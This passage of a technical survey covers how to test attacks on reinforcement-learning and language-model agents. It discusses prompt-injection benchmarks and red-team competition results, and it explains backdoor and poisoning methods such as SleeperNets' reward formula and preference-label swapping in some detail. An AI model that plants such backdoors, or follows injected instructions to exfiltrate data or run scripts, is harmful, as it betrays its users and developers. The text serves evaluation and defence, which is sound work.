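| Advis | 4,781 → 4,111 | 2,600 → 1,569 | 4,627 → 2,155 |
| SA-Reg | 4,903 → 3,796 | 3,555 → 1,129 | 6,129 → 401 |
| Radial | 4,054 → 4,028 | 3,487 → 859 | 3,114 → 543 |
| ATLA with SA-RL | 5,401 → 343 | 3,261 → 869 | 6,132 → 222 |
| ATLA with PA-AD | 4,294 → 1,934 | 3,106 → 615 | 5,781 → 1,624 |
| WocaR | 5,666 → −89 | 3,317 → 596 | 6,403 → 185 |

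Advis has the highest worst-case return on all three tasks, though its lead over Radial on HalfCheetah is small. In exchange, it has the lowest clean return on Hopper and the second lowest on Walker2d. Andam and colleagues also chose each method's final settings by its results against the same attackers used in the table, so all the scores are probably somewhat inflated. Even so, every method lost more than half its return on Walker2d, at an ε of only 0.05.

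Testing the six methods took about 8,300 processor-hours per task. A random sample of 56 settings came close to the strongest Robust Sarsa attack in the full search, so a much smaller search can be nearly as effective. Evaluators who pick the strongest of many attackers should rerun it on fresh episodes, because picking the top score tends to overstate the attacker's strength. If 2,328 equally good attackers each had a standard error of 100 points, the best would look more than 300 points stronger than it was.

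### Signs that an attack has failed

A high return under attack can mean a robust agent or a bad attack. Several signs point to a bad attack:

- A stronger method does less harm than a weaker one. SA-RL left the Pong agent with 20 points when a simple gradient attack left −10. In Andam and colleagues' tests on Walker2d, the agent trained against PA-AD kept 4,701 of its 5,781 points under SA-RL but only 1,624 under Robust Sarsa. A tester who ran only SA-RL would have reported a loss of 19% instead of 72%.
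- The attack does no more harm than noise. In 2020 Zhang and colleagues had a Walker2d agent that scored 4,480 under noise and 4,469 under the action-difference attack. It looked almost immune until Robust Sarsa brought it down to 914.
- Damage falls as the budget rises. Every false observation allowed at a small ε is also allowed at a larger one, so the best attack can't get weaker. If the measured damage drops by more than chance would explain, the search is missing attacks that it found before.
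- An unlimited budget does not succeed. With ε = 1 on a scale from 0 to 1, the attacker can show a Pong agent any picture at all, including frames from an old game. An optimised attack should do at least as much harm as those old frames. The exception is a policy that ignores its observations, which no false picture can affect.
- More search still helps. The tester should add gradient steps or training time until the damage levels off. For their most robust Atari agents, Zhang and colleagues went from 10 gradient steps to 50 and found no further loss. That rules out too few steps, but not a poor choice of J.

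The tester should also run the same attack code on an ordinary agent with a published result, such as a PPO agent on Ant. If the code can't make that agent fail, its failure against a new agent isn't evidence that the new agent is robust. Success on the ordinary agent shows that the code works, but the attacker's settings still need tuning for the new agent.

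## Testing evasion on language-model agents

An attacker who falsifies Ant's sensor readings must keep each one within ε of its true value. Text has no such natural limit, since changing one word can reverse the meaning of a sentence. Tests of prompt injection therefore restrict where the attacker may write and usually leave the wording free.

### How to build a test case

Each AgentDojo test case combines a user task with an attacker task. In one case that Hofer and colleagues use as an example, the user asks who else is on the guest list for a networking event on 26 May. The attacker wants the agent to send an email with a set subject and message to a particular address. The attack text goes into the event's calendar entry, which the agent has to read to answer the user.

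When the agent stops, one function checks whether it did what the user asked, and another looks for the attacker's email in the simulated mailbox. The checks are separate because neither result determines the other. For example, an agent that gives up when it sees a suspicious calendar entry defeats the attacker but doesn't answer the user. If testers recorded only attack success, an agent that refused every task would get a perfect score.

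The attack text has to be somewhere an outsider could plausibly write. AgentDojo has placeholders for it in locations such as email bodies and shared files, surrounded by realistic content. The example above meets this requirement because anyone can send a calendar invitation. Text planted in the user's private notes would test the agent against an attacker who already had access to the account.

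Testers also need baselines, for the same reason that Ant's testers needed random noise. Hofer and colleagues used the attacker's goal as a plain order and the same order surrounded by random characters. An optimised attack that does no better than these baselines has gained nothing from the optimisation.

Asking a language model whether an attack succeeded takes less work than writing programmed checks, but it can greatly overstate the success rate. Hofer and colleagues used GPT-5-mini as a judge to guide their search for attacks, then compared its verdicts with AgentDojo's checks. The judge never missed a successful attack, but only 52% of the attacks it judged successful against Qwen3-4B had worked, and only 29% of those against GPT-5. Its verdicts would have nearly doubled the success rate for Qwen3-4B and more than tripled it for GPT-5. This judge saw only the agent's first response,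 so one that read the whole run might do better. But an agent often says it will do something and then fails to do it, so only the final state of the mailbox shows whether the attack worked.

Programmed checks can also be wrong. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body within NIST, spent several days improving AgentDojo before using it, and fixed bugs in the default test cases. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* (January 2025) also describes three kinds of attacker task that the original lacked: running a program from an untrusted address, sending out user data in bulk, and emailing personalised phishing messages to everyone the user was due to meet. The agent often carried out each kind. Results from the original and extended versions of AgentDojo therefore measure resistance to different sets of attacks, even though both versions have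 the same name.

### Attacks written for the target

CAISI tested an agent running on the version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that Anthropic released in October 2024. This model resisted AgentDojo's existing attacks much better than its predecessor had, and the strongest succeeded only 11% of the time. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then had people write new attacks for this model, and the best of these succeeded 81% of the time.

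The team wrote the attacks using a random subset of the user tasks in the workspace suite and measured success on the rest, so the 81% does not come from tailoring the attacks to the test tasks. The attacks also worked in the banking, travel and Slack suites, which the team had not used in developing them. The model had improved against the old attacks, but testing with those attacks could not show how little the improvement would help against an attacker who wrote new ones.

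CAISI then examined five attacker tasks separately. They ranged from sending a harmless email to emailing out the user's five largest files, deleting the originals and demanding a ransom. The average success rate was 57%, but the rates varied widely. The rate was low for the data-theft task and high for downloading and running a malicious script. The script result is more worrying because a malicious script lets the attacker start other attacks on the same computer. Averaging it with the harmless email hides this risk, so a report should give the rate for each task.

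CAISI then made 25 attempts at each attack, and the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%. If every attack had the same 57% chance on each attempt, and attempts were independent, practically all of them would have succeeded well before the 25th. Success rates must therefore have varied widely between attacks, with some failing nearly every time. An attacker who keeps failing would do better to rewrite the text than to send it again.

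Whether 25 attempts are realistic depends on the environment. An attacker can easily send 25 emails, although the agent has to open them. An attacker who hides text in a company's shared document may get only one chance before somebody notices.

### How much depends on who writes the attack

Hiring people to search for injections is expensive, so Hofer and colleagues tested how well software could do it. They hand-picked 80 pairs of user and attacker tasks, 20 from each AgentDojo suite. Their gradient attack placed 30 adjustable tokens around the attacker's instruction and improved them over 800 steps, choosing from 256 candidates at each step. On Qwen3-4B, it succeeded 24.1% of the time. Their black-box attack, in which a language model writes and revises the injections, succeeded 45.2% of the time. To find an attack meant to work across many tasks, the black-box method took about 2.4 hours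 per run and the gradient method took 21.9 hours.

The success rate depended heavily on which model wrote the injections. The table compares injections written by GPT-5-mini and GPT-5, for attacks on one known user request (single-task) and attacks that have to work across many requests (universal).

| Target | Attack | GPT-5-mini as attacker | GPT-5 as attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Single-task | 36.6% | 44.6% |
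| Qwen3-4B | Universal | 10.7% | 45.2% |
| GPT-5 | Single-task | 2.8% | 4.5% |
| GPT-5 | Universal | 0.4% | 4.7% |

Knowing the user's exact request appears to give the attacker a great advantage when the attacker is GPT-5-mini, but the advantage disappears when it is GPT-5. A tester who had only GPT-5-mini would have concluded that universal attacks barely threaten GPT-5, underestimating the threat by a factor of about twelve. An attacker stronger than GPT-5 might well change the results again, and such models were widely available by late 2026.

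Automated attacks can also fail because safety training makes some attacker models refuse to write them. When Hofer and colleagues first used GPT-5-mini as the attacker, about 47% of the searches ended in an empty injection or a refusal. Some well-formed injections warned the target not to trust them. Changes to the attacker's instructions and to the scoring cut these failures to about 23%. Blank injections make a target look more robust than it is, so anyone who runs an automated attack should read a sample of the injections.

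GPT-5's 4.7% is an average over individual trials. Hofer and colleagues also report that at least one attack from four optimisation runs worked against GPT-5 on 30% of task pairs. Four trials per pair with an average success rate of 4.7% could break at most about 19% of pairs, so the 30% must come from more than four trials per pair. The testers tried the injection from each run six times, which makes 24 trials per pair. The "four attempts" in this result are therefore four different injections, each tried repeatedly, while CAISI's 25 attempts were repeats of the same attack.

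The single-task attacks on GPT-5 had almost the same average success rate, 4.5%, but they succeeded on only about 14% of pairs and were more repeatable on those. Which attack is worse depends on whether the attacker wants a particular victim or any victim.

The search for universal attacks on GPT-5 used tasks from the workspace, banking and Slack suites. The resulting injections never succeeded in the travel suite, which the average doesn't show. In contrast, CAISI found that attacks on Claude 3.5 Sonnet written for one suite worked in all four. The later model may be harder to attack with all-purpose text, or human attackers may find more general weaknesses than an automated search does. The two experiments used different models and different attack methods, so they can't separate these explanations.

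### Do attacks on small models carry over?

An attacker who can't develop an attack on the target model may develop it on a small open model instead. Hofer and colleagues tested this with 20 task pairs on which their gradient attack had worked against Qwen3-4B. The single-task injections succeeded 61.3% of the time on Qwen3-4B itself, 24.7% on the larger Qwen3-32B, and less than 2% on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Gemini 2.5 Flash was a partial exception, since the universal injections succeeded 7.7% of the time on it.

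This result covers only gradient attacks, which consist largely of odd strings of tokens fitted to one model's weights. It is weaker evidence about injections in ordinary language, but those may not transfer well between models either, because the two targets were vulnerable to different kinds. Text posing as an order from someone in authority often worked on Qwen3-4B at the first try. GPT-5 tended to ignore such orders, and the injections that succeeded against it presented the attacker's action as part of the user's own task.

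### A competition with 464 attackers

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* provides much more evidence on attacks written by people, drawn from a three-week competition. Gray Swan, an AI security company, ran the competition with government institutes and several AI developers, and offered $40,000 in prizes. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. The agent used ordinary tools in 18 of the 41 scenarios, worked on code in 15, and used a graphical interface through screenshots, mouse and keyboard in 8.

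Each scenario stopped a conversation just before the agent read the attacker's text. Participants saw the conversation so far, knew which harmful action they had to cause, and filled in one marked gap. The actions were close to what the agent was already doing. An agent sorting emails, for example, might mark a message about a contract deadline as read, so that the user would miss it. In most scenarios a program checked whether the agent had taken the action, and a language model then judged whether the agent's final reply concealed it. Participants saw the models under random names, which made it harder to favour or avoid a particular developer.

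Every model failed at least once. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* gives the overall success rate as 3.2%, which is 8,648 successful attacks divided by all attempts. But participants could see the response to an attack before deciding whether to submit it for judging, and they submitted only about a quarter of their attempts. As a share of submissions, the success rate is 12.8%.

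The gap between the most and the least vulnerable model also depends on what one counts.

| Measure | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts that caused the action and concealed it | 8.5% | 0.5% | 17 |
| Attempts that caused the action, concealed or not | about 16% | about 2% | about 8 |
| Scenarios broken at least once | 100% | 35% | about 3 |

The figure of about 2% is calculated from two published rates. On Claude Opus 4.5, 0.5% of attempts succeeded in full, and 23.7% of the attempts that caused the action also passed the concealment test. Requiring concealment doubles the apparent lead of Claude Opus 4.5. The last row favours neither model so clearly, because a single success in thousands of attempts is enough to count a scenario as broken. That result also depends on the number of attempts, which was about 19,600 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 12,000 for Claude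 Opus 4.5. For every model, successes rose roughly in proportion to attempts until the competition ended, so a longer competition would probably have broken more scenarios.

Success rates also varied by environment. Attacks succeeded in 4.8% of attempts on agents with ordinary tools, 3.1% on those using a graphical interface and 2.5% on coding agents. Gemini 2.5 Pro, however, was more vulnerable when using a graphical interface (16.2%) than with ordinary tools (8.9%), as was Claude Opus 4.5 at much lower rates (1.1% and 0.6%). Like the reversals between tool outputs and tool descriptions, these differences mean that an average over environments may not describe any deployment. The published intervals around the averages are only a few tenths of a percentage point wide, which seems too narrow because participants reused their own best templates and their attempts were therefore not independent.

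Participants could see the whole conversation, which real attackers seldom can, so the organisers call their rates an upper bound on how vulnerable an agent is within a single turn. But the rates average over all participants, including beginners and people trying out ideas, so a skilled attacker could succeed more often. When the organisers replayed successful attacks on the same models, those on the Claude and GPT models worked again at least half of the time. An attacker who already has a good injection for Claude Opus 4.5 therefore has a much higher chance of success than 0.5%.

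### Replaying the winning attacks

To measure transfer, the organisers replayed 2,679 successful attacks on every model. Attacks that had beaten weak models seldom worked on strong ones, but the 44 that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 44 to 81% of the time on each of the other models. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* also highlights this asymmetry. A tester who wants reusable attacks should therefore collect them from the most robust model available. The exact percentages are less reliable, because 44 attacks is a small number and participants could reuse a trick that worked on one model against the next.

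Replaying attacks favours models that were not originally attacked. Gemini 3 Pro, which was not in the competition, failed on 16% of the replayed attacks, while Gemini 2.5 Pro failed on 45%. Some of these attacks had been chosen because they beat Gemini 2.5 Pro, but the organisers took at most nine per model and scenario, which limits the number to 369. Even if all 369 succeeded, Gemini 2.5 Pro would still have failed on about 36% of the rest. Most of the improvement therefore remains after this correction, though participants given three weeks to attack Gemini 3 Pro would surely have raised its failure rate.

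### Are more capable models safer?

In AgentDojo's first tests, the more capable models were easier to hijack. The competition results weakly suggest the opposite. Across the 13 models, the correlation between attack success and scores on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions, was −0.31 (p = 0.3). With so few models, the 95% interval runs from about −0.74 to 0.29, so the data are compatible with capability giving strong protection, having no effect, or making models modestly easier to hijack.

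The two results can both be right. Greater capability increases the risk only while models still fail at the attacker's tasks. Once they can all reliably do a task such as sending an email, their training matters more. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both scored around 85% on GPQA Diamond, yet attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time on Gemini and 4.8% on Kimi. The largest of the three Claude models was the most robust, but the three also share much of their safety training.

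All these comparisons are less reliable because the organisers turned off extended reasoning for most models but left it on for Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Haiku 4.5 and one version of Kimi K2. In the replay, Kimi K2 failed on 30% of attacks with reasoning and 35% without it. The ranking might change if every model ran the way its users normally run it.

### Figures from developers

AI developers now publish prompt-injection results in system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models, and increasingly divide the results by how the attack reaches the model. In August 2026 OpenAI reported that direct attacks, in which the user tries to override the developer's instructions, succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol about 0.05% of the time. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*, the rate for indirect attacks was 3.77%, about 75 times as high.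 The indirect rate is the relevant one for an agent that reads emails from other people.

*GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports that OpenAI's October figures for GPT-6 Sol were 99.99% robustness to direct attacks and 97.13% to indirect ones. So 2.87% of indirect attacks succeeded, about a quarter fewer than against GPT-5.6 Sol if the tests were the same. But the same test may not be equally hard for both models. If the attacks were developed against the older model, the newer one has an advantage like Gemini 3 Pro's, and CAISI's jump from 11% to 81% shows how large such an advantage can be.

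Anthropic also reports its results by environment. One of its system cards includes a tool-use benchmark and separate tests in which adaptive attackers target particular surfaces, such as coding.

When a test allows many attempts at each scenario, readers need to know whether a success rate is per attempt or per scenario. Suppose a developer makes 200 attempts in each of 50 scenarios, and 40 of the 10,000 attempts succeed. The rate per attempt is 0.4%. If all 40 successes came in one scenario, the attack worked in 2% of scenarios, and the developer can look for a single weakness. If each success came in a different scenario, the attack worked in 80% of them, and the agent is unsafe in most scenarios against an attacker who keeps trying.

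For these reasons, comparing OpenAI's 2.87% with a percentage from another developer's card doesn't show which model is more robust. The figures may come from different environments and count different things. Developers also choose their own attackers. OpenAI generated its direct attacks with GPT-Red, an in-house model trained to find them, and Hofer and colleagues changed GPT-5's failure rate twelvefold just by switching attacker models. Even results from one developer's cards may not be comparable. Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 resisted injections better than Sonnet 4.6, but based this partly on a new benchmark. OpenAI's *Safety Overview* for GPT-6 Astra calls that model "significantly more robust to prompt injections" than GPT-5.6 Sol, a description that doesn't quantify the improvement.

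An outside test that several developers use avoids some of these problems. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 had the lowest attack success rate yet on a prompt-injection benchmark from Gray Swan. Such a benchmark uses the same scenarios and the same rule for success for every model, so its ranking is more informative than a comparison of developers' own reports. It can still become less informative over time. After the competition, Gray Swan gave developers the attacks that had succeeded against their own models to help them make the models more robust. A model trained on those attacks could do well on similar ones without resisting new ones any better. Buyers choosing between two agents would learn more by giving the same skilled attackers equal time on each, in the software where the agent will work.

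## Testing poisoning

Testers can try thousands of prompt injections on one trained agent, but each new trial of a poisoning attack requires a complete training run because the attack alters the training data. A tester who trains one agent on poisoned data and runs it for 1,000 episodes learns a lot about that agent but has tried the attack only once.

In *SleeperNets*, Rathbun, Amato and Oprea (2024) planted a backdoor in an agent that traded Bitcoin. At one setting of the attack, the success rate averaged 66.7% over three training runs, with a standard deviation of 57.7 points. Those figures are only possible if the rate was 100% in two runs and 0% in the third. Anyone who had trained a single agent would have seen either a perfect attack or a total failure, and more test episodes would only have made them more confident in that result.

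As with sampled environments, more episodes for each agent can't make up for too few training runs.

### Steps and controls

A poisoning test can proceed in this order:

1. Train several clean reference agents, each from its own seed.
2. Prepare the poison without access to the seeds that the victims will use.
3. Train fresh victims from new seeds on the poisoned data.
4. Test the victims in the unaltered environment and, if the attack plants a backdoor, again with the trigger present.
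5. Show the trigger to the clean reference agents too.
6. Train another set of agents on randomly corrupted data, with as much corruption as the attack used.

Step 2 matters because the seed sets the network's initial weights and its random choices while exploring. If the attacker tunes the poison on the same run that serves as the test, the attack may exploit chance features of that run. Someone who posts poisoned text on the web can't know how the developer's training will go. An attacker who has broken into the training computer can watch the victim learn, and a test of that attacker should allow this. In that test, the tester fixes the attacker's rule for reacting to the victims before they start training, since the poison will depend on what they do.

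The two controls rule out different explanations. Random corruption shows how much damage comes from bad data in general, as random noise did in the evasion tests on Ant. Showing the trigger to unpoisoned agents tests whether it causes the misbehaviour by itself, for example by covering part of the screen.

The right measure depends on what the attacker wants.

| Attacker's goal | What to measure in the victims | What to compare it with |
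|---|---|---|
| Lower performance | Return in the unaltered environment | Agents trained with equal random corruption |
| Induce a target policy | How often they act as the target policy would | How often clean agents already act that way |
| Plant a backdoor | Misbehaviour with the trigger, and clean performance without it | Clean agents, with and without the trigger |

A single score can't measure success for all these goals. A saboteur wants clean performance to drop, but someone planting a backdoor wants to avoid a drop, because the developer may notice it and retrain. When an attempt to induce a policy fails, the cause may be the environment rather than the agent's robustness, since the theorem on attackable environments showed that some environments rule out an efficient attack for some target policies.

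### An early backdoor in Atari games

Kiourti, Wardega and colleagues (2019), in *TrojDRL*, were the first to demonstrate backdoors in deep reinforcement learning. They trained agents on six Atari games and put a small patch in the corner of the screen in 20,000 of 80 million training states, or 0.025%. In those states the agent received a reward of +1 for the attacker's target action and −1 for any other. A strong attacker could also override the agent's actions during training, as a dishonest training company might, while a weaker one could change only the states and rewards. A third, untargeted attack rewarded random actions when the patch was present and needed more poisoned states.

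To measure the damage, they showed the trigger continuously from a random moment and counted the steps until the agent lost a life. The table gives the averages for Breakout.

| Agent | Steps with trigger | Steps without trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 723 | 613 |
| Backdoor, attacker also controls actions | 24 | 660 |
| Backdoor, attacker changes only states and rewards | 26 | 621 |
| Untargeted backdoor | 20 | 741 |

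Identifying a backdoor requires all four comparisons. The clean agent survived just as well with the patch on its screen, so the patch alone doesn't impair play. The poisoned agents played normally without the patch, so the poison hadn't made them worse overall. The backdoor is the interaction between poisoning and trigger, which for the attacker with control of actions is (24 − 660) − (723 − 613) = −746 steps. The standard deviations are large, between about 360 and 550 steps for the agents that weren't failing, so the differences among the long survival times are probably noise.

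### How false rewards plant a backdoor

Giving a fixed bonus for the target action, as Kiourti and colleagues did, works only if the bonus outweighs the other rewards the agent expects. Suppose the target action is turning right, and at one triggered frame turning right ends the episode in a crash, while driving on would bring a further return of 10. If the reward is +1 for turning right and −1 for driving on, with γ = 0.99, then turning right is worth 1 and driving on is worth −1 + 0.99 × 10 = 8.9. The agent learns to drive on, so the backdoor fails.

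A larger bonus would fix this case but can worsen the agent's clean behaviour. Rathbun and colleagues construct a small environment in which the agent takes the slow route to its goal because a longer journey passes through more states where the bonus might appear. In a second environment they construct, no fixed bonus works, however large, because the agent can forgo it once and collect it many times later.

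Their solution is to cancel the future. Let u⁺ be the target action, δ(s) the state s with the trigger added, and V(s′) the expected return from the next state s′ under the agent's current policy. In a triggered state, the attacker replaces the reward with

- 1 − γV(s′) if the agent takes u⁺, and
- −γV(s′) if it takes any other action.

A learning agent values an action by its reward plus γV(s′), the discounted value of the next state. The false reward cancels γV(s′), so the target action has a value of exactly 1 and all others have a value of 0. In the example, driving on now receives a false reward of −9.9, which offsets the discounted future value of 9.9.

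A triggered state is now worth at most 1 to the agent, whatever its real prospects, so the agent would learn to avoid promising states where it had met the trigger. The attacker therefore also adds γ[V(s′) − V(δ(s′))] to the reward of the preceding step. This replaces the value of the triggered state with the value of s′ without the trigger, so every clean state keeps the value it would have had without an attack.

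Rathbun and colleagues use these two corrections to prove that a policy is optimal under the false rewards exactly when it always takes u⁺ in triggered states and is optimal for the original task everywhere else. The proof assumes that triggered states never occur naturally, and it concerns optimal policies, which real training only approaches. The attacker doesn't know V, so the SleeperNets attack waits until an episode has finished and estimates V from the rewards the agent collected after each step.

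### SleeperNets in six environments

Rathbun and colleagues tested the attack on PPO agents in two Atari games, two driving tasks, a simulated robot and a Bitcoin market. They compared it with TrojDRL and BadRL, which poisons only the states where the target action would do the most harm. To give the attackers similar access, they used the version of TrojDRL that can't override actions and a version of BadRL with a hand-made trigger. The budget is the share of training observations that the attacker may poison, and each success rate is an average over three seeds.

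| Environment | Target action | Budget | SleeperNets | TrojDRL | BadRL | Clean return with SleeperNets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | Move right | 0.03% | 100% | 99.8% | 99.3% | 100% |
| Q*bert | Move right | 0.03% | 100% | 98.4% | 47.2% | 100% |
| Car Racing | Turn right | 0.5% | 100% | 73.0% | 44.1% | 97.0% |
| Highway Merge | Merge right | 0.5% | 100% | 57.2% | 0.2% | 99.0% |
| Safety Car | Accelerate | 0.5% | 100% | 86.7% | 70.6% | 96.5% |
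| Trade BTC | Bet everything on a fall | 0.005% | 100% | 97.5% | 38.8% | 100% |

The last column gives the return without the trigger as a percentage of an unpoisoned agent's, capped at 100%.

The three attacks perform almost equally well in Breakout but very differently in Highway Merge, so a tester who used only Breakout could not have told them apart.

The perfect scores in the SleeperNets column need some qualification because the table reports each attack at its best setting, and SleeperNets had more settings to choose from. In Car Racing, Rathbun and colleagues tried six, and three of them gave success rates between 22% and 29%. The 100% therefore applies only to an attacker who has found the right setting, which might take several training runs. An agent with no backdoor also turns right some of the time, so a success rate in the low twenties may just reflect ordinary driving. The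 published tables don't include results for clean agents shown the trigger, which would settle the question.

The clean returns are uncertain. In Safety Car, the standard deviation was 25.4 points across three seeds, so the 96.5% figure has a standard error of about 15 points. The attack may have left the agent's clean return unchanged or reduced it considerably.

An attack's success rate is also an imperfect measure of the harm it does. Rathbun and colleagues recorded clean episodes, added the trigger to every observation, and calculated how likely the agent was to choose the target action. They never let the triggered agent continue, so they didn't measure the consequences of its actions. They suggest that the Bitcoin trader was easy to poison because it could correct a bad bet the next day. Kiourti and colleagues counted the steps until the agent failed, which is a better measure of harm.

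In Highway Merge, with other settings fixed, SleeperNets' success rate rose from 1.1% at a poisoning budget of 0.1% to 95.1% at a budget of 0.25%. Testing only at 0.1% would have made PPO agents look resistant to this attack. At 5%, the attack still succeeded nearly always, but the clean return fell to 77.4%, which a developer would likely notice.

### Getting the trigger to the agent

A backdoor does nothing until the trigger appears in the trained agent's observations, so using one combines poisoning with evasion. Those observations can be harder to access than the training data. In Trade BTC, the trigger was an extra on-off input that Rathbun and colleagues had added to the market data. In Safety Car, four distance sensors reported an object on every side of the robot at once, in a simulator that contains only one such object. It isn't obvious who could produce either signal in a deployed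 system.

When testers write the trigger directly into the digital observation, they measure the success rate under perfect delivery. The chance of real-world misbehaviour is that rate multiplied by the chance that the trigger remains intact despite the effects of the camera, lighting and any image compression. If the trigger is a sticker on a road sign, testers should photograph it from several angles and distances.

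Testers should also try inputs that resemble the trigger without matching it. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* includes this check for a backdoor that made a language model switch from English to German after a trigger phrase. A similar phrase rarely set it off. A backdoor that reacts to near misses is easier for an attacker to use, but ordinary users are also more likely to set it off by accident before the attacker does.

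### How much does the attacker need to know?

Unlike the SleeperNets attacker, the attacker in *Execute Order 66* (Foley, Goldstein and colleagues, 2022) could not control the rewards. It could only change some of the images that the agent saw in training, by a few brightness levels per pixel, but it knew the agent's network weights throughout.

The method is called gradient alignment. A PPO agent learns by moving its weights in the direction that lowers a training loss. The attacker defines a second loss, which falls as the agent becomes more likely to misbehave in a chosen situation, and adjusts the images to minimise

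1 − cos(∇L_train, ∇L_adv),

the cosine being taken between the gradients of the two losses. When the gradients point the same way, every ordinary training step also teaches the misbehaviour.

The attack worked well in Breakout when the attacker had full knowledge of the victim. Foley and colleagues altered 5% of the training images by at most 8 levels out of 255. The trained agents took the attacker's chosen action 97 to 99.5% of the time when a faint pattern of vertical lines covered a quarter of the screen. Seaquest, a harder game with 18 possible actions, needed more poison. Altering 25% of the images there produced the chosen action in one particular state 66 to 93% of the time. In three of the four cases, the clean score fell by almost half or more. In the other, the chosen action was close to what clean agents already did, and the score didn't fall.

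Then they computed the poison on one Breakout agent and trained a different agent on it. Although they altered every training image, the new agent never took the target action in any of the four attempts.

Without knowledge of the victim's weights, the attack failed even with twenty times the budget. The successful attacks continually fitted the poison to those weights, so they are little evidence of what an outsider could do by publishing doctored recordings of a game. The failure is also weak evidence of safety, because it comes from one method in one game, and Foley and colleagues describe it as an initial experiment.

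Xu, Qu and Rabinovich (2022), in *Spiking Pitch Black*, had much more success against agents whose internals the attacker couldn't access. Their attacker poisons the environment. In LunarLander, where the agent learns to land a spacecraft, the attacker controls the wind to try to make the craft hover near the right-hand flag for at least 1,000 steps instead of landing. It has no access to the victim's learning algorithm or the simulator's physics. It observes the victim's flights, summarises them with a neural network, and changes the wind every 80 episodes. The attacker is itself a reinforcement-learning agent, and it is penalised for the distance between the victim's behaviour and the target and for changing the environment.

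Xu and colleagues trained the attacker on one kind of learner, then used it on others. An attacker trained on deep Q-networks brought PPO agents to the target behaviour within three changes of wind. Agents using a simpler policy-gradient method needed ten changes, perhaps because they update their policy more slowly. On a second task, crossing mountainous terrain, the attacker changed the elevation of the ground. It succeeded completely, but only by altering the terrain by 40 to 54% of the maximum distance allowed, which a developer inspecting the training environment might well notice.

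In LunarLander, "success" means that the attacker's own network scored the victim's flights as more than 90% similar to the target. Counting how many craft hovered for 1,000 steps would be a more independent measure. Comparing the victims with agents trained in random wind of the same strength would show how much the attacker's choices contributed.

Two differences between these attacks probably explain why one failed and the other succeeded. Foley and colleagues' poison exploits the gradients of a particular network, whereas wind pushes a spacecraft in the same direction whatever network is steering it. Xu and colleagues' attacker also kept watching the victim and adjusting the attack, while the poison for the unseen Breakout agent could not be adjusted to that agent's progress. But the experiments also differ in task, goal and budget, so they can't show which difference mattered. Testing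 both attackers in the same environment, with and without letting them watch the victim, would separate the explanations.

Research on image classifiers had this problem earlier. In 2021 Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues pointed out in *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* that researchers had tested attacks with the same goals in inconsistent settings, so nobody could tell which were more effective. They found that success depended heavily on the testing set-up and built a common benchmark. Work on agents has more to standardise, because the environment and the learning algorithm vary as well as the data.

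### Agents that learn from their context

Some agents learn new tasks without any change to their weights. *Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning Under Reward Poisoning Attacks* studies attacks on a transformer trained on many tasks, which learns a new one from the record of its own recent actions and rewards. Falsifying those rewards leaves the weights unchanged, as in evasion, but corrupts what the agent learns about the task, so the poisoning controls are the right ones. Fresh trials need much less computation here, because the agent learns a new task in a few hundred steps instead of a training run.

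The researchers compared a learned attacker with random corruption. Both could falsify 40% of the rewards. Regret is the reward lost compared with always choosing the best option. Each figure is a mean over ten replications.

| Task | Measure | No attack | Random corruption | Learned attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five-armed bandit | Regret | 11.5 | 37.2 | 59.4 |
| Linear bandit | Regret | 3.4 | 6.6 | 71.4 |
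| Grid with two goals | Reward | 306.8 | 266.2 | 143.5 |

Random corruption accounts for about 54% of the damage in the five-armed bandit, 25% in the grid and 5% in the linear bandit. Without random corruption as a control, a reader would attribute all of the damage to the attacker's skill.

Random corruption is a control and can't replace a trained attack, because using it alone can rank algorithms in the wrong order. In the five-armed bandit, Thompson sampling, a standard algorithm, had a regret of 34.2 under random corruption, slightly better than the transformer's 37.2. When each faced an attacker trained against it, Thompson sampling's regret was 94.3 and the transformer's was 59.4.

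The random and learned corruptions don't match exactly in size. The researchers cut the random changes down to fit the budget, while the learned attacker could exceed it and incur a penalty. A stricter control would use as much random corruption as the attacker actually used.

### Swapped preference labels

Developers also train language models on preference data, pairs of answers in which the better one is labelled. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) adjusts a model to fit those labels. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) analyses an attacker who switches some of these labels to the other answer.

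They assume a simple model that scores each answer by a weighted sum of its features, ψ · θ. Swapping one mark then shifts the gradient of the training loss by

β(ψ_preferred − ψ_other),

where β is a setting of DPO. The shift is the same whatever the current weights θ, so the attacker can calculate it in advance. If g† is the gradient of the clean loss at the weights the attacker wants, the attacker needs a set of pairs whose shifts add up to −g†. Training on the altered data then settles at those weights. The feature vectors have length at most 1, so each swap contributes at most 2β, and the attack needs at least ‖g†‖/(2β) swaps.

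The loss is a sum over all the pairs, so doubling the dataset with similar pairs roughly doubles g† and, by this bound, the minimum number of swaps. Yang and colleagues also cite a proof by Nika and colleagues that an attacker who adds new pairs must add them in proportion to the size of the dataset. The poisoned share of the dataset is therefore the natural measure of budget for these attacks.

The experiments mainly test whether a search can find the right pairs to swap. In one, Yang and colleagues took 50 real comparisons, swapped seven, used the result as the target, and tested whether two algorithms could identify the seven swapped pairs. Both did. The retrained model ended up 0.224 away from the clean one and only 0.012 from the target. But the target was reachable by construction, and the swaps changed 14% of the data. An attacker who chose a different target might find that no set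 of swaps gets close. Seven random swaps would also have moved the model, but the experiment doesn't show how far.

### Poisoned text for a command-line agent

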